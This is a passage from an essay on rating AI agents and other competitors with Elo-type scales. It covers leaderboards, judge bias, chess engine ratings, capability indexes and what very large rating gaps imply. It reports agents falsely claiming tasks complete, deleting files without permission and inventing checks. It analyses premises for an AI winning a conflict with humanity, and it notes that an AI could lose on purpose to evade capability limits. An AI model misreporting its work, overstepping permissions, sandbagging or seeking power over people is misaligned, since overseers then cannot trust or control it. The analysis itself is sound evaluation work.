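Arena (2026) tells users that its system may switch to another model when a response seems likely to fail and break the session. Both models then contribute to the outcome, which could blur the comparison.

The ranking now averages four signals with equal weight:

| Signal | What Arena measures |
|---|---|
| Task completion | How often the user confirms that the task is done |
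| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | How well the agent follows the user, including after a correction |
| Bash reliability | How rarely the agent's own mistakes make a computer command fail |

Arena's changelog describes early flaws in two of these signals. Steerability counted only the turns after a user's correction, so an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight when told would have scored 80%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would have scored zero. Since 30 September, Arena has counted every turn it can judge, so agents also earn credit for getting things right the first time. The command-line signal measured how quickly an agent recovered from an error, so an agent that made no errors earned nothing. Many models' results on that signal changed after Arena revised it on 12 October.

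These changes make scores harder to compare over time. On 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first of 49 models at +12.19%, with about 1.8 million sessions. In a later Arena chart, Claude Opus 5.5 leads at +20.35%. Some of that rise is probably real progress, but the signals and the average model had also changed in between.

On 18 November Arena introduced a new version of the ranking, which shows points instead of percentages. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), covering 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions, gave these figures four days later:

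| Model | Index | Task completion only | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1487 | 1338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1380 | 1334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1329 | 1346 | $8.38 | no figure |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1291 | 1293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1275 | 1237 | $1.65 | 23 minutes |

The 107-point gap between the top two means only that Fable 5.2 did better on average across the four signals. It doesn't imply the 65% win rate that the Elo formula would give, because no user compared the two on the same job and Arena doesn't use a Bradley-Terry model for this index. Fable 5.2 did no better than the other two Claude models at getting users to confirm that the task was done, so most of its lead must come from praise, steering and the command line. An owner who only wants finished jobs would have little reason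 to pay almost four times as much for it as for Opus.

The scores also depend on what people use the site for. In one week around the launch, users set 160,480 tasks. About 26% were writing or debugging code, 11% were research, 11% were planning and brainstorming, and 10% involved images or video. A model that is excellent at spreadsheets and average at code wouldn't stand out in that mix, which may be one reason Arena now publishes separate indexes for coding, other work and chat.

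A rating that names only an agent's model leaves out the effect of its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, and the choice of harness sometimes made a big difference to the cost even when success rates were similar.

### Businesses in competition

Andon Labs' vending competitions determine the winner by bank balance, so they don't need a judge. But there are too few games to support a rating yet. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four competitive games described earlier, so it finished ahead of each rival at least three times. A 75% score corresponds to a lead of 191 points, but the 95% range for three wins in four games runs from about 250 points behind to 880 ahead.

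The solo version, Vending-Bench 2, has a similar limit. Andon Labs averages five simulated years per model. Pairing each of model A's years with each of model B's gives 25 comparisons, but they all come from ten runs. If A wins all 25, that is still good evidence that A is better, because two equal models would produce that result only once in 252 tries. Like any perfect record, though, it is very weak evidence of how large the gap is.

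### Robots tested in many places

A robot policy is the program that decides how a robot moves, and a generalist policy is meant to handle many different tasks. Researchers usually test generalist policies on fixed tasks in a fixed setting or in a central competition, but both methods cover few situations. *RoboArena* (2025) uses a network of evaluators who test policies on real robots in their own surroundings. An evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which and says which did better, and the organisers combine these preferences into one ranking.

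With seven policies and more than 600 pairwise tests, this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional centralised testing did, probably because the settings varied. A policy that works only under one laboratory's lights and on one kind of table should lose its advantage when evaluators across the network test it.

Six hundred comparisons spread evenly over 21 pairs of policies give about 29 per pair. For two policies of roughly equal skill, 29 direct comparisons leave a standard error of about 65 points in the rating gap. A joint fit also uses results against the other five policies, which lowers the standard error to about 35 points. Such a test can separate policies that are 100 points apart, but neighbours in the ranking may well be in the wrong order.

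A rating gap in a ranking of this kind predicts which policy the network's evaluators would prefer on the sort of task they tend to choose. It doesn't predict how often the robot succeeds, which a factory owner also needs to know. If one policy puts the cup on the shelf in 20% of attempts and another in 10%, both fail in 72% of cases (assuming independent attempts), and the rating then depends mostly on which failure looked less bad.

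### Driving scenarios as opponents

*AGI-Elo* avoids this problem by matching agents only against test cases. Its experiments cover six established datasets, each attempted by between 7 and 20 models or people. For driving, a test case is a traffic situation, and the agent is a program that has to deal with it.

Many driving tests give a graded score, so *AGI-Elo* converts the result of each attempt into a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as the score of a match. After fitting the ratings, it can reverse the conversion to predict an agent's result on a test case in the original units.

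When scores are graded, a rating may not show how often a program fails. Suppose one program always drives a little clumsily and scores 0.9, while another drives perfectly nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, scoring zero. Both average 0.9, so they get about the same rating. The formula converts that score to 9:1 odds, but only the second program fails one time in ten. A scoring rule can reduce the problem by penalizing crashes far more than clumsiness, but the penalties have to be applied before anyone fits the ratings.

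The updates follow Glicko, a 1999 refinement of Elo's system by the statistician Mark Glickman, in which every rating has its own standard deviation σ to show how uncertain it is. A result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. The discount is

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²σ²/π²), with q = ln(10)/400

where σ belongs to the opponent. Suppose a driving program rated 1500, with a σ of 100, succeeds in a scenario rated 1700. If the scenario's rating is exact, g is 1 and the program gains 41 points. If the scenario has a σ of 200, g is 0.84 and the gain is 34.

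*AGI-Elo* also puts a number on how far an agent is from mastering a task. It imagines an "oracle", an agent that reaches a chosen score even on the hardest test case in the dataset. By the Elo formula, the oracle's rating is

R_oracle = R_hardest + 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

where S is the chosen score. The gap to mastery is the oracle's rating minus the agent's. For a program rated 1500 and a hardest scenario rated 2300, it comes out as follows:

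| Score required on the hardest scenario | Oracle's rating | Gap to mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2300 | 800 |
| 90% | 2682 | 1,182 |
| 99% | 3098 | 1,598 |

This calculation depends on the rating of a single scenario, and that rating is probably the least certain in the dataset. At most 20 agents attempt each scenario. Even if half of them succeed, the scenario's rating has a standard error of about 78 points. If they all fail, which is likely for the hardest scenario, its rating depends on the starting value the system gave it. A mislabelled scenario that no agent could pass would have the same problem. Using the scenario at the 99th percentile of difficulty instead would make the gap more stable, but it would ignore the rarest dangers.

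The definition also assumes that the dataset accurately represents the real world. This is a strong assumption for driving, because the events that matter most are very rare. A program can master every scenario in the dataset and still encounter a new one on the road.

### What a judge's errors do to a gap

In GDPval-AA and *RoboArena*, a judge decides which of two pieces of work is better, and different judges often disagree. This disagreement limits how large a rating gap can appear. Suppose each judge independently picks the better piece with probability a. Two judges then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². We can use the agreement rate to find a, which sets the widest rating gap that one judge's votes can show, even if one agent's work is always better.

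| Two judges agree | Each picks the better work | Widest gap one judge can show |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 167 |
| 70% | 82% | 259 |
| 80% | 89% | 358 |
| 90% | 95% | 502 |

At 70% agreement, an agent whose work is better 95% of the time wins only 78% of the votes, so a 511-point gap shrinks to about 224 points. In this calculation, a panel of three judges deciding by majority picks the better work 91% of the time, which raises the limit on the measured gap from 259 points to about 404. This works only if the judges make different mistakes.

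AI judges are faster and cheaper than experts. Arena uses automatic scoring to give new models a rating while it waits for human votes. The best-known weakness of AI judges is a bias toward their own responses. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that they choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people would choose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, a judge with this bias would choose its own answer in 68%, which moves the model from 70 points behind to 131 ahead.

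Some of this preference may be deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved preference from bias by using tasks whose answers can be checked. A judge is right to prefer its own correct answer to a rival's wrong one, but the preference is harmful when its own answer is wrong. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will also sometimes pick its own by chance, which can look like bias. Correcting for this by comparing the judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's leaves only 51% of the examples in earlier findings statistically significant. The bias is real, but earlier measurements probably overstated how often it occurs.

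Barring a model from judging itself doesn't remove all favouritism. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favour related models, such as those in the same family, and that this bias is harder to detect. The safest arrangement is a panel of judges from several companies, with no judge scoring a related model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the first GDPval-AA ranking, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places. Any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put a Google model first, but it could still have moved Google's models up a few places.

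Length and style can have a similar effect on human voters. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an agent that always writes more than its rivals gains 70 points for nothing. The usual remedy is an extra term in the Bradley-Terry fit, like the one Arena uses for an answer's position on the screen:

gap = R_A − R_B + b × (difference in length)

The fit estimates b from all the votes, and the ratings then compare models as if their answers were equally long. In May 2026, Arena corrected for another bias in the same way. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters favoured a model from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

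Such corrections can remove too much. A report may be longer because it covers more, and the fit can't distinguish that from padding. Where possible, it is better to have somebody check the substance directly. AA-Briefcase compares success at the task separately from presentation, and since July 2026 Arena has published a leaderboard that also accounts for the factual accuracy of answers.

Better judging doesn't correct the bias that arises when companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this practice on Chatbot Arena using more than two million comparison records, and LMArena disputed its claims, as The Decoder reported. The 100-point boost in its simulations would make an agent appear to have a 64% chance of beating an equally skilled rival. Rating the released model only on new votes removes that advantage.

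After its October update, Artificial Analysis drew 60% of its index from tests with private questions or answers, so companies can't train their models on them. But a company can still submit ten versions of a model, and outsiders can't check whether the hidden tasks resemble real work.

### How close each system comes to action with lasting consequences

An action has lasting consequences if a mistake today makes next month harder. These systems differ most in when they stop watching.

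| System | Setting | Last moment that affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval and GDPval-AA | Realistic tasks without a client | Delivery of the files |
| Arena's agent indexes | Real jobs for real users | End of the session |
| Vending competitions | Simulated street | Day 365 |
| *RoboArena* | Real robots in real rooms | End of the attempt |
| *AGI-Elo*, driving part | Traffic scenarios from a dataset | End of the scenario |

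GDPval and *AGI-Elo* are the furthest from real-world action. In GDPval, no band uses the stage plot, so leaving out a monitor doesn't disrupt a show. In *AGI-Elo*, a driving program's bad choice in one scenario doesn't make the next one harder. *RoboArena* has physical consequences, since a robot can knock over a real cup, but each attempt is short and doesn't measure the effects of wear, breakages or a kitchen that gets messier during the day.

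Arena's tasks come closest to real work. In one week users downloaded files from Agent Mode more than 50,000 times, and agents can now submit changes to a user's own software project. But Arena finishes scoring the work before anyone has used the result for long. It found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the whole job as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may well praise the agent and confirm the task as done, so bluffing can raise two of the four signals.

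In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, with 27 models and 90,000 sessions, to track misconduct such as unauthorised actions and false claims of completion. Arena found agents that had deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never made. The four signals in the main ranking don't include these failures, so both the index and the ranking matter when choosing an agent for work that is hard to undo.

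The vending simulations are the best at letting consequences build up. An agent that overspends in February has less to invest in March, and a bad supplier can hurt it for months. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines, and by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers can send them requests. The machines are in different offices with different customers, so their profits aren't a fair way to compare the agents. Moving agents between offices at random every few months would allow a fair comparison, although each agent would inherit its predecessor's stock and reputation.

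Arena could better measure whether work lasts by keeping its existing design and checking back with users later. Suppose users approve 85% of agent A's jobs and 80% of agent B's, but 20% of A's approved jobs turn out to be broken within three months, compared with 5% of B's. A would rank higher on the session scores, but B would rank higher on the later check because 76% of its jobs would still be working, compared with 68% of A's.

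## What very large gaps do and do not imply

Claims about very large rating gaps usually rest on extrapolation. Suppose A takes 76% of the points against B, B takes 76% against C, and C takes 76% against D. Each step is 200 points, so A is rated 600 points above D and should take 97% of the points against D, even if the two have never met. This prediction depends on the gaps adding along the chain and on using the right curve to turn a gap into a score. At large gaps, there are few results to show which curve is right.

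### One gap, two predictions

Elo's original bell curve and the formula that replaced it both give the higher-rated player a 76% win rate at a gap of 200 points. Results between neighbours in a chain of players spaced 200 points apart therefore fit either one, but the two predictions diverge as the gap grows.

| Rating gap | Underdog wins, Elo formula | Underdog wins, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
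| 600 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 59 |
| 800 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 317 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 90,000 |

Under the logistic formula, every extra 400 points divides the underdog's odds by ten, while under the bell curve the divisor grows as the gap widens. Both curves fit the same results between closely rated competitors, but at a gap of 1,200 points their chances of an upset differ by a factor of 90. Anyone who converts 1,200 points into "a thousand to one" is assuming the logistic curve, perhaps without realizing it.

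### When masters play amateurs

Chess has the best data on lopsided contests. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million FIDE-rated games from 2007 to 2010 and found that favourites generally scored less than FIDE's table predicts. With a 240-point lead, they scored about 76% instead of 80%. The predictions fitted well once Sonas multiplied every rating gap by five-sixths. At gaps of 700 to 900 points, favourites scored between 98% and 100%, which is compatible with either column of the table above.

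One reader of the article suggested that FIDE's 400-point cap could have stretched the scale by letting strong players keep gaining points from weak opponents.

The mismatch later grew. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, a Chess.com report on Sonas's later work, players with a 400-point lead scored 87% in 2008–2012 and 79% in 2021–2023. The formula predicts those scores for gaps of 330 and 230 points. FIDE compressed the lower ratings in 2024 in response.

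The most extreme pairings are rare. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's count of 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, and the underdogs scored seven. If every gap had been 750 points, the underdogs' expected score would have been 2.6 points under the Elo formula and 0.8 under the bell curve.

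This might mean that upsets are more common than either curve predicts, but incorrect ratings could also explain it. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) discusses Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player who beat much higher-rated opponents at a 2023 tournament while listed at 1845. Regan estimated her real strength at up to 2398, because she had improved while the pandemic kept her from playing rated games. Against an opponent rated 2500, FIDE's table predicts that she would score 1% of the points if her strength were 1845 and 36% if it were 2398.

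At very large gaps, a few such errors can account for most of the points the weaker side scores. Suppose the true gap is 1,200 rating points, but one opponent in fifty is really as strong as the favourite. Those few opponents take 1% of all the game points, ten times as much as all the others should take together. The favourite's score falls to 98.9%, and the gap appears to be about 780 rating points. The results of lopsided games therefore depend at least as much on the accuracy of the ratings as on the shape of the curve.

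### Human and engine ratings

The top chess engines have ratings about 750 points above those of the best humans (near 3600 versus near 2850), but few results connect the two scales because engines and humans rarely play on equal terms. De Billoëz's *Real engine ELO* (2026), a forum thread among engine testers, begins with the puzzle that Stockfish 17.1 has a rating of almost 3800 on one blitz list and 3600 on the matching rapid list. John Kominek, one of the testers, replies that neither list is wrong, because they are separate pools that nobody has linked.

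Engine ratings have needed repeated correction to match human ratings. The Swedish list SSDF lowered its engine ratings by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, when its top ratings looked too high compared with human ratings. Errors also appear at lower ratings. SmallChess, a Chess Stack Exchange contributor who distributes a small engine listed at about 1950, received complaints from users with much lower FIDE ratings who had beaten it convincingly.

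Kominek also ran an experiment that shows how a long chain can go wrong. He rated several versions of Stockfish at different search budgets, measured in positions examined per move. Up to about 262,000 positions, the versions all played one another. Above that, each version played only itself at other budgets. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600.

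Those figures put the older versions hundreds of points ahead, but Kominek expected version 15.1 to beat version 10 easily if they met with equal budgets. He later played versions 10 and 11 against each other at 537 million positions per move. Version 10 had the higher rating from self-play, yet version 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475.

The older versions were good at exploiting the mistakes of weaker copies of themselves, and at each step up the chain this raised their ratings as if it were general strength. Anyone rating AI systems far above human level faces the same danger, because the only intermediate opponents available beyond the best human are other AI systems. Kominek's remedy is to match each version directly against many different versions, both stronger and weaker.

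### Draws, luck and perfect play

Part of the difference between the Stockfish versions came from draws. From version 12 on, the engine could always draw certain of the starting positions, however strong its opponent. If the weaker side is sure of a draw in a share d of contests, its score can't fall below d/2. The gap then has a maximum:

**largest possible gap = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)**

The same formula applies when chance alone decides a share d of contests with even odds.

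| Share of contests drawn for certain, or decided by chance | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 10% | 511 |
| 1% | 920 |
| 0.1% | 1,320 |

A 1,200-point gap is therefore possible only if pure chance and guaranteed draws together account for no more than about one contest in 500. Few real-world activities are likely to be that free of luck.

In chess, draws become more common as play improves. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analysed 7.7 million games and found that the share of draws rises from 22% when the two players' average rating is 1800 to 40% when it is 2400. These draws show how better defence can pull scores back towards 50%, although the weaker side could not have forced all of them.

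Perfect play limits how far any opponent can be rated above a given player. Computer scientist Ed Felten makes this argument in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Suppose Alice makes an error on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She averages one error every two games, which Felten simplifies to half her games being error-free. In those games she holds her own even against a perfect opponent, and so collects half the points. If she loses all the others, she still scores 25% overall, so the perfect opponent can be at most about 200 rating points above her. If her errors are independent, 61% of her games are error-free, and the limit falls to about 145 points.

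Felten relied on Regan's research to put perfect play near 3600, and expected progress in computer chess to level off within a few years. Regan's later figures show how uncertain that ceiling is. His linear extrapolation of how often players choose the engine's top move reaches 100% at a rating of 5400. But even the top programs choose the same move only 75% to 80% of the time, so complete agreement is a poor definition of perfection. Counting any of the engine's top three moves as a match gives a ceiling of about 4000, and counting only those of the three within half a pawn of the best gives 3900.

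Nobody has a similar estimate for running a company or planning a campaign, but many individual tasks do have a ceiling. Two agents that both file a correct tax return have tied, even if one would be much better at a harder job. A rating based mostly on such tasks can make a large difference in ability look small. Long contests can have the opposite effect.

### Is Elo the natural measure of progress?

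Even when ratings predict the odds correctly, equal rating gaps may not represent equal differences in ability. Chess programs' ratings had risen by about 50 points a year, and Felten used this to argue that exponential growth in computing power and better algorithms had brought only linear growth in skill. Some readers objected that the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in quality.

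Felten answered by defining a second scale, ExpElo, which in effect turns Elo ratings back into Bradley-Terry strengths. The two scales make identical predictions. A 50-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33, so the same history can be described as a constant gain of 50 points a year or as a strength that doubles every 2.4 years. Rescaling in this way can turn any linear growth into exponential growth, or the reverse.

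Felten chose between Elo and ExpElo by appealing to what chess players already do. The United States Chess Federation sorts its members into classes 200 points wide, and it chose Elo over ExpElo long before anyone was arguing about AI. This is a fair reason to prefer Elo for describing a chess career, since moving up a class always means gaining the same advantage over the class below. But Arpad Elo took the class width from existing custom, and no one had shown that climbing from 1000 to 1200 takes as much learning as climbing from 2600 to 2800.

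Another reader, Sami Liedes, argued that results only put players in order, so any number attached to the order is arbitrary. This is too strong, because if gaps add, results also determine the odds between any two players, and arbitrary numbers would predict those odds badly. But results don't determine whether to measure ability by the odds or by their logarithm. Felten accepted that Liedes might be right about chess, but thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition program gets wrong. Even with that measure, a drop in errors from 2% to 1% could be described as an improvement of one percentage point or as a halving.

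### Is Carlsen's lead a hundred times larger?

The choice of scale also caused a dispute on an internet forum about how widely human ability varies. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have popularised charts that place the least intelligent person and Einstein close together, with a lot of room above them. One participant objected that in many fields the best are far above the middle. He argued that in chess the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the median player is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median player and a very weak one.

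The calculation uses rough ratings of 0 for the very weak player, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen.

median over weak: 10^(1000/400) = 316

Carlsen over median: 10^(1850/400) = 42,170

42,170 / 316 = 133

The arithmetic is correct, and Carlsen's odds against the median player are 133 times the median player's odds against the weak one. The mistake is to treat this ratio of odds as a ratio of differences in ability. In Elo points, Carlsen's lead over the median player is only 1.85 times the median player's lead over the weak one. A player as far above the median player as the median player is above the weak one would be rated 2000, and a second step of the same size would reach 3000, which is already higher than Carlsen's rating.

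A chart that places players along a line needs a measure that adds. Elo points do, while odds multiply.

The choice of scale matters even more when the comparison includes an engine. The forum discussion used a rating of 3620 for Stockfish 15, which comes from an engine list and is only loosely comparable to human ratings.

| Player | Rating | Share of the way to the engine, in points | Share of the way, in Bradley-Terry strength |
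|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0 | 0% | almost 0% |
| Median | 1000 | 28% | 0.00003% |
| Carlsen | 2850 | 79% | 1.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 3620 | 100% | 100% |

People fill most of the line when it is measured in points, but they all fall in the lowest 1.2% when it is measured in strength, which is close to the picture the objector was arguing against. Someone who uses odds to place Carlsen far above ordinary players has to accept that the same measure puts the engine far above Carlsen.

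The range of human ability can look narrower on measures with a true zero. A participant in the same discussion recalled that the psychologist David Wechsler, writing in 1935, compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities such as running, and often found that they differed by a factor of only two or three. Achievement could still vary much more if several abilities multiply together. For example, five factors that each vary 2.5-fold would produce results that vary about 98-fold. Chess ratings can't settle whether the range of human ability should mean the range of the separate abilities or the range of the results.

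### How an assumed curve creates equal steps

Lewis turns this into a general objection to measures of AI progress. To ask whether that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that existing measures get their equal units from a modelling assumption, and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a leading example.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They combined scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models, most of which had taken only some of the tests. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows:

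score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

With α equal to 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% puts it two units above. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores. The curve relating scores to units is the same as in the Elo formula, with an added slope.

The size of a unit depends on that curve. On the logistic curve, going from 10% to 50% is exactly as large a step as going from 50% to 90%. Suppose we instead used an asymmetric curve that rises slowly at first and quickly near the top, such as

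score = 1 − e^(−e^x)

The first step would then be 1.57 times as large as the second. Both curves put models in the same order on a single benchmark, and if they fitted the scores equally well, we could not tell from the data which steps were really equal.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Replacing each model's index value with its rank gives a correlation of about 0.97 with the original, so any reasonable curve would give much the same overall picture. The larger worry is that people write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks respond more sharply to small improvements, a steady rise in capability could look like an acceleration. The index can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark has the same kind of curve. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones,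 and suggests that this might explain part of the acceleration the index shows in 2024.

If all the slopes were equal, the ECI would reduce to the Rasch model, and each unit would multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Success would still mean answering benchmark questions correctly. Dropping the assumption about the curve leaves a trustworthy order but no units.

Another measure shows how much can depend on the choice of unit. The research organisation METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That is a gain of 426 minutes, more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, or 1.3 doublings. Lewis takes the comparison in minutes as a sign that minutes are the wrong unit for capability, though they may well be the right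 unit for planning work.

Epoch AI claims less for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than many readers of its charts do. It says a single ECI value is meaningless on its own, and it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. At launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that describing a model by one number is an oversimplification. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defends the scale because it draws on more data, from more varied tasks, than time horizons do. The broader data make the index a better summary of benchmark results, and a change in its trend is worth investigating,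 but they don't establish that ten points always represent the same amount of ability.

### Placing human experts on the index

A human reference point might let the index show how far AI has moved beyond people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add one in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026). It entered groups of people as if they were AI models, using published human scores on the same tests.

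| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

These estimates use Ho and colleagues' original units, before Epoch AI rescaled them. The order looks sensible only because the lab had removed eight benchmarks, out of 38, with questions that are easy for people but have been hard for AI models. With those eight included, average humans ranked above the experts. Researchers had mostly tested average humans on common-sense puzzles and experts on difficult science questions, so beating AI models where those models were weak raised the average humans' estimates. Most groups had only two to four scores each.

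The lab then tried four scales instead of one in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). As of late August 2026, the best AI models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average humans but not experts. On long practical tasks, the closest of the four to real-world action, they were level with skilled generalists.

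Even these placements depended on strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the software found several incompatible solutions without further information. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every scale, and favored solutions that rated each new AI model above its predecessor. Four of the ten final runs still put the human groups in different places, mainly on the practical tasks. The data can support the claim that AI leads on some abilities and trails on others, but not yet a precise point gap between the best AI and the best people.

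### From 1,000 points to winning a conflict

Suppose a company announces that its AI is 1,000 points above the best humans at acting in the world. Taken literally, this gap implies that the best human would win about one in 317 contests against the AI under the conditions of the rating. Concluding that the AI would also win a conflict with humanity requires at least six further premises.

1. The gap comes from measurement. Direct contests alone would have to number about 7,800 to give a gap this large a standard error of 35 points. Intermediate opponents reduce the number, but they would have to be other AI systems, with the risk that Kominek found in Stockfish's self-play. An organiser could meet this standard with short simulated tasks. For projects that take people a year, it is currently out of reach.

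2. The contests resemble a conflict. An AI that is far better at running shops and writing reports probably has skills that also matter in a struggle for power, such as planning and persuasion. It may have had no practice against opponents who are trying to deceive it or switch it off. The amateur-level programs that beat KataGo are a warning that a huge lead in ordinary play can hide a weakness, although people would first have to find that weakness, perhaps with little time to do so.

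3. A lead over the best humans is also a lead over humanity. People can divide the work, check one another's plans and use AI systems of their own. The Policy Lab's committee of experts outranked its single expert, and a government has far more people and specialists than a committee. Large groups also disagree and react slowly, and an AI can run many copies of itself. The premise could therefore fail in either direction, and it needs a contest between the AI and real organisations.

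4. The AI's lead is worth more than humanity's resources. People begin with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations. If that head start is worth 1,000 points, the two sides are even, and if it is worth 1,400, humanity is a 10:1 favourite. No one has measured its price. The chess results with missing pieces show that it would depend on how well each side uses what it has, and on whether the AI could gain resources before anyone resisted.

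5. A single result decides the matter, and luck has little effect on it. If people had 220 independent chances to stop the AI, and needed only one to succeed, a one-in-317 chance each time would give them even odds overall. But an AI that survived its failures could also keep trying. The outcome then depends on which side can afford to lose, and a rating based on separate contests contains nothing about that.

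6. The AI would enter such a conflict and be able to act in it. A rating measures how well an agent pursues a goal, so it gives no information about which goals the agent has. A very capable AI might have no aim that conflicts with human interests, or might lack access to the systems it would need. Evidence for this premise has to come from tests of the AI's behaviour and of the controls around it.

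Doubts about these premises matter more than a few hundred extra points. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the rating applies to the conflict, and assume even odds if it doesn't. The AI's overall chance of winning is then 0.6 × 99.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Raising the gap from 1,000 points to 1,400 adds about 0.2 percentage points to that chance, while raising the 60% to 70% adds about five. The 60% is invented, but any substantial doubt about whether the rating applies produces the same pattern.

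A 1,000-point lead is still cause for concern. An 80% chance of losing would be disastrous, and several of the premises could be wrong in ways that favour the AI. If the lead came from varied contests with equal resources, it would be good evidence that people should not expect to outplan the AI at similar tasks. Safeguards that rely on a person spotting the flaw in the AI's plan would then be hard to defend, whatever the lead implies about a war.

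### Limiting how far AI may exceed human ability

Regulators could also use a relative scale to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. For example, they could require AI companies to show adequate safeguards before their systems passed a set lead over people. Someone would first have to choose how to measure that lead. One option is prediction error, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

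Lewis compares prediction error to human reaction time, which has precise units and a real zero but is only loosely related to intelligence. A relative scale would better suit a limit on AI capability, because it compares AI systems directly with people on the same work. A limit of 200 points above the best human teams on a stated set of tasks would allow the AI to take at most 76% of the points against them. Regulators could check this limit, because a gap of that size takes only about 137 contests to measure.

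A relative scale would also have problems. A limit of 1,000 points would be far harder to check than one of 200. The human teams would improve, especially if they began to work with AI, so a fixed limit would permit more capable systems each year. A company could also stay under the limit by having its AI lose on purpose. Ordinary rating systems assume that competitors are trying to win, so the test would need a way to ensure that the AI was.
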